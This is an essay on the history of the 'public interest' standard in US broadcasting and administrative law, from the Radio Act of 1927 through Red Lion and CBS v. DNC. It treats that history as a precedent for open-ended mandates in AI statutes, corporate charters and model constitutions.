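# The "public interest" standard in US regulatory law as a precedent for open-ended AI mandates

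## What an open-ended mandate is and who gives it content

The public interest standard is the requirement in United States broadcasting law that a radio or television station's license serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" (some clauses have "or necessity"). Congress wrote the phrase into the Radio Act of 1927 and kept it in the Communications Act of 1934, which still governs broadcast television. Neither act defines it. The Federal Radio Commission (FRC) was responsible for deciding what the phrase required until 1934, and its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has been responsible since. Brotman (2017), in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, reviewed ninety years of statutes, rulings and policy statements and found that Congress, the courts and the FCC had left the meaning unclear.

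The phrase "public interest" is an open-ended mandate, a binding instruction that names a broad goal and leaves its content to whoever applies it (the interpreter). In US regulation the interpreter has usually been an agency or a court. It can also be a company's board of directors or, now that companies train AI models on written principles, a model. People who draft laws, charters and instructions for AI use similar phrases, and broadcasting regulation provides a long record of what happens after one is adopted.

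### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour," from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines the difference by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards, when reviewing what someone did. Kaplow treats the law's level of detail as a separate matter. A speed limit that varied with vehicle weight, rainfall and the slope of the road would be complicated but still a rule.

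Rules and standards also divide the work differently. To set a limit of 55, a legislature has to study roads and accidents and agree on a number, but after that the driver only has to read a sign and the police officer a radar gun. Writing "reasonable" takes very little effort, but every driver, officer and judge then has to decide what it means on a given road on a given night. Lawmakers draft the law once and others apply it many times, so a rule tends to be worth the extra drafting where much the same situation comes up again and again. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule fits some situations badly, as 55 is too fast on ice and needlessly slow on an empty desert highway.

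The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1997) required drivers to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, the grade and width of the highway, its surface and the view ahead. In *State v. Stanko*, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) held that, despite its list of factors, this part of the statute was void for vagueness as a criminal offense because it gave people too little notice of what it forbade. In a later case, the court ruled that the state could not convict another driver under that provision on his speed alone. A later version of *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* sets numerical limits, including 70 miles an hour by day and 65 by night on many highways and 25 in urban districts, and still requires drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed below those limits.

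*Stanko* concerned a criminal penalty under a state constitution, so it does not govern radio licenses. It is still a useful comparison because Montana's legislature had issued a standard without appointing anyone to define it before the police enforced it. Congress used a much vaguer phrase for radio, but it created a commission to define that phrase.

### How a US agency works

Congress creates a federal agency by statute, describes its task, and delegates to it the power to fill in and apply the law. The Constitution requires Congress to include an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Agencies usually know more about their field than the legislators who set them up or the judges who review them. They can also drift from their purpose through internal pressure or through capture, in which the regulated industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Caputo (2025), in *(When)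 Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, treats administrative law as the tools that legislatures and courts have built to empower agencies despite this knowledge gap and the risk of drift.

An agency can give content to its mandate in two ways. In rulemaking, it publishes a proposal, takes public comment and then issues a general rule with an explanation. In adjudication, it decides one case at a time. License renewal, the periodic decision whether a station may keep its frequency, is a form of adjudication, and the FRC relied almost entirely on such decisions. Brotman notes that in its seven years the FRC never issued a coherent definition of the public interest. It ruled on individual stations' practices and left broadcasters to draw their own conclusions.

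Whoever loses before an agency can generally go to court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs this judicial review, the court examines whether the agency kept within the law and gave adequate reasons. Brotman uses a 1983 article by Robert Pacholski to explain how judges review an FCC decision on the public interest. First, they ask whether the FCC may consider a particular factor at all, such as the efficiency of a communications service. Pacholski thought judges should be strictest on this question, which is one of law. Second, they ask whether the facts are right, for instance whether the proposed service really is more efficient than existing ones. Third, they look at how the FCC weighed everything together, and normally intervene only if the result is "arbitrary and capricious".

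### What a reviewing court can demand

Three lines of Supreme Court decisions do most of the work. The oldest involves a statute that itself contained the words "public interest".

In 1937 a utility holding company, Federal Water Service Corporation, filed a reorganization plan with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Over the next two and a half years, while the SEC considered a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 shares of its preferred stock. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert their shares as other preferred stockholders could, because it believed earlier court decisions barred people in a position of trust from such trading.

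According to the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the earlier decisions did no such thing. The SEC then defended its order on a different ground, its own long experience with reorganizations. Congress had given it ample power to act on that experience, since it could block terms "detrimental to the public interest or the interest of investors or consumers". But the SEC had not made a judgment based on that experience when it issued the order. The Court held that judges must assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and may not supply a missing reason by deciding for themselves what the public interest required. This requirement applies only to agencies. Courts regularly uphold acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated, as Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*,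 and appeals courts affirm lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

Justice Hugo Black complained in dissent that the majority was sending the case back only so that the SEC could "use more words", and what followed partly bears him out. The SEC reconsidered, explained at length how buying stock during a reorganization sets managers' interests against those of the investors they represent, and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result in an opinion by Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier. The managers still lost, but the SEC now had a public account of what its mandate meant in this situation. The 1947 decision also settled that an agency may develop a standard case by case without first issuing a general rule.

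Under *Chenery*, an agency must stand by its reasons. Those reasons must also be good enough, and the leading case on this requirement is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to protect their occupants automatically, with either airbags or self-fastening seatbelts. It dropped the requirement in 1981. Manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, and the agency said it could no longer predict that many more people would wear seatbelts. The U.S. Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary. If detachable belts did not work, the natural response was to require airbags, but the agency's explanation never discussed that option. The Court wrote that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not mean it to consider, overlooks an important aspect of the problem,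 gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. An agency must also justify reversing a settled policy.

In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of a duty that courts have applied for over a century. It still leaves agencies a lot of room, because judges may not substitute their own view of good policy for the agency's. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *State Farm* and reversed an appeals court that had thrown out FCC orders for inadequate reasoning.

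From 1984 to 2024, the agency often decided what a statute meant. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act could cover a whole industrial plant as well as each of its smokestacks. It held that where a statute is silent or ambiguous, judges must accept any permissible reading the agency offers, even one they would not have chosen. Six justices overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may draw on the agency's view, particularly one it has held consistently since the law was new, but it does not bind them.

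For open-ended mandates, *Loper Bright* changes less than this suggests. The majority accepted that some statutes, on their best reading, give the agency discretion, and its examples include terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". Under such statutes, a court fixes the outer limits of the power and then checks, as in *State Farm*, that the agency reasoned properly within them. Bolinder (2026) insists that judges must establish what authority Congress granted, and how far it extends, before they look at the agency's reasons. "Public interest" seems to be a phrase of the same kind, though the Court did not list it in that passage. If so, judges will decide for themselves whether a subject lies within the FCC's reach, and the FCC will keep most of its freedom to decide what the public interest requires there.

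### Where a mandate on AI can sit

An open-ended mandate on AI can appear in a statute that binds developers, the companies that train and release AI models. It can also appear in a company's charter, as with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a named public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Or it can appear in an instruction to a model. The wording may be almost identical in all three, but the interpreter differs. An agency or court interprets the statute, the directors interpret the charter, and the model interprets the instruction as it composes an answer.

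A developer can put such an instruction in the text a model reads before each conversation, or can train the model on it. Training on written principles starts with a model that has learned to predict text and can write fluently, but has no settled way of responding to people. The developer writes a list of principles, called a model constitution. In the method Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it. Further training on the rewritten answers makes similar ones more likely. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Many of these choices are used to train a scoring system, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model being trained toward answers that score well. This process changes the numbers inside the model, so the principles can influence its answers even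 when it isn't given their text. When a principle contains a broad phrase, the model comparing the answers gives the phrase meaning in each comparison, based on what it has learned about how people use the words.

*Chenery* and *State Farm* govern federal agencies, not boards of directors or AI models. Caputo would apply part of their method to AI systems that make governance decisions, requiring them to give reasons and follow a set procedure so that people who cannot judge the decision itself can still check how the system reached it. He describes his analysis as preliminary.

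### The question

The long use of "public interest" supports at least three conclusions. The phrase may constrain interpreters even though nobody has defined it, because everyone involved can see that some decisions do not serve the public. The constraint may instead come from the hearings, the written reasons, the courts and a Congress that can rewrite the statute. In that case, a drafter who copies the phrase into a charter or a model constitution gains little unless similar checks surround it there. Or the phrase may hardly constrain anyone, and interpreters would have made the same decisions without it.

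Brotman's history has material for all of these. The Supreme Court in 1940 called the standard "a supple instrument for the exercise of discretion" and meant it as praise. A former FCC commissioner said successive leaderships had "oscillated wildly between enthusiasm for the public interest standard and distaste for it", and Tom Wheeler, days before he stepped down as FCC chairman in 2017, called the public interest "a pretty malleable concept". The FCC has granted nearly every application to renew a broadcast license. That could mean the standard requires very little, or that stations, knowing they could lose their licenses, mostly did what the FCC wanted before it had to ask. The renewal figures alone are not enough to tell which.

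## How "public interest" got its first meaning in radio, 1927 to 1943

The phrase came to radio from the railroads. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), the Supreme Court let states regulate private property whose use was "affected with a public interest". *The "Public Interest" Standard* (Krasnow and Goodman, 1998) traces the longer wording, which adds "convenience" and "necessity", to an Illinois railroad statute of 1887 and from there to the federal Transportation Act of 1920, which brought certificates of "convenience and necessity" into interstate regulation. The "necessity" requirement meant that a railroad had to show a need for any service that duplicated an existing one. *Defining the Public Interest in Terms of Regulatory Necessity* (Shorenstein and Veraldi, 2003) explains that customers would otherwise pay for construction that brought them no benefit.

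Radio stations on the same frequency can drown each other out, but the Radio Act of 1912 required the Secretary of Commerce to license every qualified applicant. By November 1925, almost 600 stations shared 96 channels and another 175 applicants were waiting. Secretary Herbert Hoover tried to fit stations in by limiting their power and hours, but in April 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that he had no authority to do so. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and the next day Hoover gave up and urged stations to regulate themselves. Instead, almost 200 new stations went on the air by February 1927, on whatever frequencies they liked, while older ones switched channels and raised their power. The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."

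Hoover told a conference of broadcasters and officials in 1925 that the ether was "a public medium" and that its use had to benefit the public. The delegates endorsed the idea but apparently couldn't agree on a definition, and Congress didn't produce one either. Senator Clarence Dill, the leading Senate sponsor of the Radio Act of 1927, explained why to Newton Minow, who became FCC chairman in 1961. The drafters knew they needed a legal standard for granting some licenses and refusing others. A young man on the committee staff, who had worked at the Interstate Commerce Commission (the railroad regulator), suggested "public interest, convenience and necessity" because his old agency used it. Dill recalled that it "sounded pretty good", so they took it. This account relies on Dill's memory more than thirty years later, but Krasnow and Goodman found no other origin for the phrase in the legislative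 history.

### The statute around the phrase

*Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984) reprints the 1927 Act and most of the statements and decisions that gave "public interest" its early meaning. The Act created a commission of five, one from each of five geographic zones, and told it to grant a license if doing so would serve "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Congress changed the order of the words from section to section, with no sign that it intended a difference in meaning.

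Much of the Act was more specific. A broadcasting license lasted three years at most and gave no right to the frequency afterwards, and applicants had to waive any claim based on earlier use. The commission had to distribute licenses fairly among states and communities and refuse them to any company a federal court had found guilty of monopolizing radio. A station that gave airtime to one candidate for office had to offer rivals the same opportunity. Stations had to announce paid material as paid.

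The Act gave the commission some power over programs but also limited that power. Section 4 let the commission "prescribe the nature of the service" each station would provide and require stations to keep records of their programs. Section 29 denied it "the power of censorship" and barred any regulation or condition that would "interfere with the right of free speech". The same section banned obscene, indecent and profane language.

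### How the FRC filled it in

In March 1928 Congress passed the Davis Amendment to the Act, which required equal radio service across the five zones. Before working out the zones' quotas, the FRC called on 164 stations to justify staying on the air, and heard them all within two weeks in July. Afterwards, according to Kahn, there were 62 fewer broadcasters. Others had to reduce their transmitting power, consolidate or accept probationary renewals, and fewer than half of the 164 avoided all of these outcomes.

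The FRC published its principles on August 23, after it had decided the cases. During the hearings, broadcasters had often criticized it for not defining "public interest", and some argued that a statute so uncertain was unconstitutional. The FRC answered that no definition could cover every situation that might arise, and that the phrase was no vaguer than "unfair methods of competition", which the Supreme Court had accepted in another statute. It expected the Court to define "public interest" case by case.

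Some of the principles concerned engineering. The FRC preferred having slightly fewer stations to making listeners suffer interference, and it would not license a broadcaster who failed to keep a proper check on the station's frequency. Other principles concerned programs. The FRC objected to big-city stations that mostly played commercial phonograph records, because people could easily buy the records and the station kept out another that might have broadcast original material. It thought that reading out merchandise prices usually offended listeners, but conceded that in places such as Iowa this might serve as a kind of local market. It also thought that rival owners who used their stations to abuse each other were wasting airtime on a private matter. An irregular schedule counted against a station, and its owner's character, finances and past record could too.

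There were far more would-be broadcasters than channels, so the Federal Radio Commission treated the standard as comparative. A station could serve the public reasonably well and still lose its place to one that served it better. The scarcity of frequencies became the main justification for regulating radio differently from newspapers. Scarcity was a good reason to refuse some applicants, but it didn't determine which ones. Selling the channels, or keeping the stations that had arrived first, would also have prevented interference. The commission's preference for original programs over records came from the commissioners' own view of what listeners needed.

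The FRC went further in its 1929 Great Lakes statement, which arose from a dispute among Chicago-area stations. If a station were like a telephone company, the FRC reasoned, it would have to carry anyone's message at a regulated rate, and people with a hobby or a grievance would crowd out better programs. It compared stations instead to electric companies, whose duties are to the people who use the light, not to those who want to sell the company coal. Stations therefore had to meet "the tastes, needs, and desires of all substantial groups among the listening public". That meant a mixture of music, religion, education, news, weather, market reports and discussion of public questions, though the FRC set no hours for each. The FRC also extended the Act's rule on political candidates into a general principle that opposing views on important issues should get a fair hearing.

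Stations devoted to a single creed or cause, many of them owned by religious organizations, did poorly under this test. The FRC called them "propaganda stations", though it did not mean this as an insult, and said the air did not have room for every school of thought to have its own station. It would not close existing ones on that ground alone, but it would give them less desirable channels and hours. The FRC treated advertisers more gently, although they also used the air for private ends, because they paid for everyone else's programs. This distinction made economic sense, but no one could have inferred it from the words "public interest".

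The industry was moving in the same direction. In March 1929 its trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), adopted standards that discouraged stations from playing most commercially available records between 6 and 11 p.m. and from running ordinary commercial announcements between 7 and 11. Stations may have been doing what the regulator wanted before it required them to, but it is hard to be sure, since Kahn notes that many people at the time were wary of commercialism on the radio anyway.

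### Brinkley, Shuler and the ban on censorship

The first serious test of the FRC's program principles was KFKB in Milford, Kansas, one of the most popular stations in the country. John R. Brinkley, who controlled it, had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills and made a fortune implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their virility. Three times a day, he spent half an hour on the air diagnosing listeners from their letters. On April 1, 1930, he prescribed for 44 people he had never met and told 34 of them to buy his own numbered remedies from druggists who paid a fee on the sales. From February to April that year, about nine-tenths of the station's $37,901 income came from his hospital and his druggists' association.

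The FRC voted three to two against renewing the license. It found that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station only in his personal interest. In 1931 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the decision. Judge Charles Robb wrote that Congress "very evidently" did not want broadcasting to be a mere adjunct of a particular business, and that a station's past conduct was a fair guide to its future conduct. He also declined to substitute the court's judgment for the commission's. In 1930 Congress had ended the court's power to revise licensing decisions as it thought just, limiting it to questions of law and requiring it to accept factual findings supported by substantial evidence unless they were clearly arbitrary.

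Brinkley argued that the FRC had censored him. Robb replied that nobody had examined his broadcasts before they aired, and that taking note of past conduct "is not censorship". Robb didn't discuss Section 29's other prohibition, on conditions that interfered with free speech. An owner who can lose a station over past broadcasts has a strong reason to be careful about what he airs next.

KGEF in Los Angeles was a harder case because its owner was giving opinions rather than selling medicine. Bob Shuler, a Methodist minister, used the station to attack judges, the bar association, the board of health and the Roman Catholic Church. He once announced that he would disclose damaging information about an unnamed prominent man unless he received a hundred dollars, and several people sent money. California courts had convicted him twice of trying to obstruct justice through his broadcasts. The FRC's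 examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewal, but the commissioners refused it, partly because the programs were "sensational rather than instructive".

The appeals court agreed in 1932. Judge Duncan Groner accepted that the First Amendment protected Shuler from restraint in advance, but held that the government could refuse to renew the license of someone who had used it to broadcast defamatory and untrue material. Shuler remained free to say the same things elsewhere. Groner also held that the government had not taken Shuler's property, because a license was only a permission. He compared it to a state permit for a wharf. The federal government could order the owner to demolish the wharf without compensation if it obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

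These decisions gave the FRC a great deal of power. Ordinarily, a court hearing a defamation suit decides whether the statement was false and how much the speaker owes in damages. Shuler instead lost his station in an administrative proceeding about whether his programs, taken together, served the public. Some of his conduct would have violated almost any reading of "public interest," but the description "sensational rather than instructive" would also have fit many newspapers.

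### The Supreme Court reads the phrase in context

The first Supreme Court decision on the substance of broadcasting law was about a frequency that two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC, shared. A station in Gary, Indiana, applied for the frequency, and the FRC granted it and closed both Chicago stations, though the case involved no misconduct. The Gary station served a steel-making region of about 800,000 people, most of them born abroad. It broadcast programs for Hungarian, Polish, Mexican and other listeners, and explained safety devices to mill workers. WIBO was profitable and obeyed the rules, but mostly carried commercial programs that Chicagoans could hear on other stations. WPCC broadcast only religious programs, which were also available elsewhere. Under the Davis Amendment's quotas, Illinois had 55 percent too many radio facilities and Indiana had 22 percent too few.

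In *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes denied that the phrase was so indefinite as to give the FRC unlimited power. Judges were to read it "by its context, by the nature of radio transmission and reception", and by the scope, character and quality of the services offered. Later opinions repeated this passage to answer the charge of vagueness. That answer was easier to give in 1933 than later, because the context in this case included a quota system with percentages.

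Congress had a chance to rewrite the standard the next year. At President Franklin Roosevelt's request, the Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC, which took over the FRC's powers and the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers over telephones and telegraphs. The act kept both the licensing phrase and the ban on censorship. The main fight was over a proposal to reserve a quarter of broadcasting facilities for educational and other nonprofit organizations. Congress asked the FCC to consider the idea instead, and in January 1935 the FCC recommended against it, on the understanding that commercial stations would give such groups plenty of airtime. According to Kahn, the stations did not do so. Congress had by then watched the FRC for seven years, so its decision to keep the phrase suggests that it found the FRC's interpretation acceptable. The broadcasting industry, which was prospering,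 also supported the bill.

The "supple instrument" description comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's January 1940 decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Pottsville Broadcasting Co.* The dispute was procedural, over an appeals court's order telling the FCC how to proceed, so the Court decided nothing about programs. In the sentence containing the description, Justice Felix Frankfurter also defended the criterion as definite, calling it "as concrete as the complicated factors for judgment" in such a field allowed.

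Two months later, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that harm to a competitor was not in itself a reason to refuse a license. A newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, wanted to open a station there. WKBB, just across the Mississippi, was already losing money, and more than half of the advertisers the newspaper was counting on had bought time on WKBB. A railroad in WKBB's position could have argued that nobody needed a second line. But Congress had left broadcasting open to competition, and its purpose was "to protect the public", not existing stations. The FCC could still consider competition where it threatened listeners, for instance if both stations might fail. The injured station could also appeal, since it might be the only party with enough at stake to point out the FCC's legal errors.

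Justice Owen Roberts, who wrote the opinion, added that the FCC had "no supervisory control of the programs, of business management or of policy". That statement is hard to reconcile with the KFKB and KGEF decisions, and it caused trouble three years later.

### The network rules

By the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to a national network, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 percent of nighttime broadcasting power. The FCC investigated for three years, hearing 96 witnesses over 73 days and collecting more than 8,000 pages of evidence. In May 1941, with two of its seven members dissenting, it issued the Chain Broadcasting Regulations ("chain" was the usual word for a network).

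The rules targeted the contracts between networks and their affiliated stations. NBC and CBS forbade affiliates to carry any other network's programs. In 1939 the smaller Mutual network had exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to stations across the country, including NBC and CBS affiliates in towns with no other station. NBC and CBS invoked their contracts, and thousands of people could not hear the games. A second kind of clause stopped a network from offering a program to another station in an affiliate's area even if the affiliate had turned it down. When Mutual's Buffalo affiliates passed over a popular discussion program, another Buffalo station tried and failed to get it.

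The FCC banned the first clause and narrowed the second. It cut the maximum length of affiliation contracts from five years to two, limited the hours a network could claim on a station's schedule, and protected a station's right to reject programs and set its own advertising rates. It also restricted networks' ownership of stations. The FCC suspended an eighth rule, against one company running two networks, so that rule had not taken effect when the case reached the Court. All of the rules worked through licensing, so a station with a forbidden contract could not have a license.

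NBC and CBS sued, and in *NBC v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to two. The networks wanted the FCC only to police interference, like a traffic officer. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, answered that the Act also gave it the burden of "determining the composition of that traffic". He argued that the FCC could not use a purely technical standard to choose between two applicants who were equally sound in finances and engineering. He also gave the example of a town with room for only two stations, where one man could obtain both licenses and broadcast the same program on each. The stations would not interfere with each other, but the town would lose half its service.

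Frankfurter based the decision on two other clauses of the 1934 Act as well as on "public interest". One required the FCC to "encourage the larger and more effective use of radio in the public interest", and the other authorized it to make "special regulations applicable to radio stations engaged in chain broadcasting". He left it to the FCC to judge whether the rules were wise, since it had evidence for its findings and had promised to reconsider if experience proved it wrong.

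The networks also argued that the standard was too vague to be a valid delegation. Frankfurter cited *Nelson Brothers* and a 1932 railroad case, *New York Central Securities Corp. v. United States*, in which the Court had found that a similar phrase gave enough guidance when read with the purpose and requirements of its statute. In 1953, in *FCC v. RCA Communications*, the Court still insisted that Congress had not handed over "unbounded discretion". Frankfurter also said that some applicants would always have to go without a frequency, so a refusal could not by itself violate the First Amendment. He said the case would have been "wholly different" if the FCC had chosen among applicants by their political, economic or social views. He didn't mention that the FRC had given worse channels to stations that had a creed to promote.

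Justice Frank Murphy dissented, and Roberts agreed with him. Murphy accepted that the network contracts might well be harmful and that the FCC's remedy might be the right one, but objected that Congress had never authorized it. The Act listed what a license applicant had to disclose, and network contracts were not on the list. When Congress was concerned about similar contracts between telephone and telegraph companies, it had told the FCC to study them and report back. Murphy also quoted Roberts's sentence about business management from *Sanders Brothers*. He might have let the FCC weigh a particular station's commitments when that station applied for a license, but he said the FCC had "reversed the order of things" by using station licenses to remake an industry it had no direct power over. He thought regulatory restraint mattered more for radio than for most businesses, given how governments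 in Europe were using it.

Murphy's reading of the clause on chain broadcasting was less convincing. He took it as a response to technical interference, since powerful network stations were then drowning out small ones. An early draft of the clause did begin with power and wavelengths, but Congress dropped that wording and enacted a general authority. Still, Murphy raised a point that the majority passed over lightly. Without that clause and the one about "more effective use", the FCC would have been deriving control of a national industry from the undefined terms "interest", "convenience" and "necessity".

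The decision alarmed broadcasters. NAB (1943), in its *Special Legislative Bulletins*, told members that control over what Americans heard had passed to "a single all-powerful Commission" that could dictate news, music and drama. The decision did not give the commission that much power. It concerned contracts, the Act still banned censorship, and the rules gave stations more freedom to choose their programs. But the phrase "the composition of that traffic" is broad, and the NAB could see that a later commission might use it to justify more control over programs.

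### What a reader in 1927 could have predicted

The Court said that context gave "public interest" its meaning. If so, a careful reader of the 1927 Act should have been able to foresee most of these results, but the record on this is mixed.

| Result | What the 1927 Act offered | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stations close to reduce interference | Power to assign frequencies; licenses give no lasting right | Yes |
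| Gary gets a Chicago frequency | Fair distribution among states and communities (the quotas came in 1928) | In outline |
| Opposing views on public issues deserve a fair hearing | Equal opportunities for political candidates only | Doubtful |
| Records and price advertising count against a station | A duty to announce paid material | No |
| Religious stations get worse channels | Nothing specific | No |
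| KFKB and KGEF lose their licenses over past programs | Power to prescribe the nature of the service, but a ban on censorship | Could have gone either way |
| Existing stations get no protection from competitors | Railroad wording that suggests protection; clauses against monopoly that suggest the opposite | Could have gone either way |
| Network contracts become grounds for refusing a license | Power to make special rules for chain broadcasting | Some rules, but not these |

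The predictable results mostly follow from the specific clauses, and a reader could have reached them without the words "public interest". In *NBC*, even some of the context was new, since the clause on "more effective use" entered the law only in 1934.

The phrase "public interest" ruled out the argument that a station was its owner's to use as he pleased, and Brinkley had little to say against that. It was much less help in deciding which programs the public needed. The commissioners decided that themselves, and the 62 broadcasters who were off the air by August 1928 learned the principles too late to follow them. Stations that applied for renewal in the 1930s were better placed because they could read the FRC's statements and the court decisions as well as the Act.

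## Detailed duties built on the phrase, 1946 to 1979

By the early 1940s the courts had confirmed that the FCC could judge stations by their programs, but the FCC had largely stopped reviewing those programs. Its engineering, legal and accounting staff checked renewal applications, and the commissioners approved them in batches. Chamberlin (1982), in *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow*, found that nobody compared what stations had promised in their last applications with what they had aired. One commissioner, Clifford Durr, began abstaining from renewal votes because he couldn't tell whether the stations were serving the public interest. He and his staff then examined the records of stations whose licenses were about to expire. The results bothered the other commissioners too, and in April 1945 the FCC gave more than twenty stations temporary renewals while it decided what to do.

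### The Blue Book

In March 1946 the FCC published *Public Service Responsibility of Broadcast Licensees*, famous as the Blue Book because of its cover. Durr, Edward Brecher of the FCC's staff and Charles Siepmann, a former BBC executive, were mainly responsible for the contents. The Blue Book argued at length that the ban on censorship did not stop the FCC from considering a station's programs as a whole. In support, it quoted the broadcasters' own trade association, the NAB, which had told Congress in 1934 that the licensing authority had a "manifest duty" to decide whether an applicant was giving the public adequate service.

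The FCC said it would consider four things when a license came up for renewal. Stations should give a reasonable share of their time to sustaining (unsponsored) programs, because advertisers were unlikely to pay for experiments or programs that appealed to small audiences. They should also carry live local programs and discussions of public issues, and avoid excessive advertising. Some stations had been moving unsponsored programs to after 11 p.m., and the FCC warned that this would not count as public service.

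The FCC also planned to measure all this. It defined each type of program. For example, a show interrupted by advertisements less than 15 minutes apart counted as commercial even if no sponsor had paid for the show itself. Each year the FCC would pick seven days at random from different months, and stations would report what they had broadcast on those days. At renewal, it would compare this "composite week" with what the station had promised. But it set no percentages, so each station had to work out for itself what proportion was "reasonable".

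The NAB's president and the magazine *Broadcasting* attacked the Blue Book for three months. The FCC's new chairman, Charles Denny, vowed not to let anyone weaken it, then left in 1947 to become an executive at NBC. The Blue Book had cited WBAL in Baltimore as a bad example, but in 1951 the FCC renewed the station's license by four votes to two, despite a rival application. According to Kahn, the FCC neither vigorously enforced the policy nor officially repudiated it. The composite week remained in use until 1981, but for the rest of the 1940s and all of the 1950s nobody at the FCC seriously examined the forms that reported it.

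### The fairness doctrine

In 1941 the FCC ruled that a station could not use the air to argue for its owner's opinions. It reconsidered in 1948, heard 49 witnesses, and in June 1949 issued a report that let stations editorialize. In return, stations had two duties, which together make up the fairness doctrine. They had to give a reasonable percentage of their time to public issues and give people with opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard.

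The second duty required the station to seek out other views itself, not just accept replies from anyone who asked. The station did not have to give each side equal time or balance every program, and it could choose the subjects, the format and the speakers. The FCC would ask only whether the station had made a reasonable effort, and it promised to forgive honest mistakes. The FCC thought it could judge this without taking sides. If a station let only the supporters of a bill in Congress speak, for example, the FCC could see the problem without deciding whether the bill was good.

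Kahn calculates that at most a bare majority of the commissioners supported the report. Ten years later Congress added language to the Communications Act recognizing the duty to air conflicting views. In 1967 the FCC applied the doctrine to cigarette advertising, so stations that carried the advertisements also had to make time for the case against smoking. In 1974 it stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

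The fairness doctrine reached the Supreme Court through a complaint about a fifteen-minute program broadcast in November 1964 by WGCB, a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. On the program, the conservative preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked the station for free time to reply, and when it refused, he complained to the FCC.

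The 1949 report had already mentioned that fairness might require a station to give airtime to someone it had specifically attacked. The FCC ruled that Hargis had personally attacked Cook, and that WGCB should have sent Cook a tape, transcript or summary and offered him time to respond. It also ruled that the station had to give him the time whether or not he would pay. In 1967 the FCC made this duty a general rule and gave stations one week to notify the person attacked. It also required stations that endorsed a political candidate to offer the other candidates a chance to respond. One federal appeals court upheld the order about Cook, and another struck down the new rules.

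In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld both the order and the rules without dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, nobody had a First Amendment right to a license comparable to the right to publish a pamphlet. Since the government could have divided each frequency among several users by the day or hour, he argued, it could take the milder step of requiring a single licensee to let others use it occasionally. White held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters.

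The broadcasters replied that stations would avoid controversy if they might have to give free airtime in response to every attack they broadcast. White thought this was speculative and said the Court could reconsider if it turned out to be true. He added that the FCC could insist that stations cover public issues, which was the doctrine's first duty, but the FCC hardly ever did. Chamberlin found one decision enforcing that duty, a 1976 ruling against a West Virginia station that had failed to cover strip mining, and the FCC rejected every similar complaint that followed. This weakens White's answer considerably, although it does not show that stations avoided controversy.

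After *Red Lion*, two groups asked the FCC to go further and require stations to sell airtime for comment on public issues. Business Executives' Move for Vietnam Peace had tried to buy one-minute spots on WTOP, a Washington radio station that refused to sell time for messages on controversial issues. The Democratic National Committee wanted a ruling that stations could not, as a general policy, refuse to sell such time to responsible groups. The FCC turned both down, but an appeals court reversed its decisions. In *Columbia Broadcasting System v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by seven votes to two.

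Chief Justice Warren Burger relied partly on the Communications Act's provision that broadcasters are not common carriers, which have to accept any paying customer. He also thought that wealthy people could dominate a system of paid access, and that the FCC would have to supervise stations' everyday decisions about whom to put on the air. In a passage that Brotman quotes, Burger wrote that Congress wanted broadcasters to have "the widest journalistic freedom consistent with" their public obligations. WTOP still had to cover the war fairly, but it could choose who spoke about it on the air.

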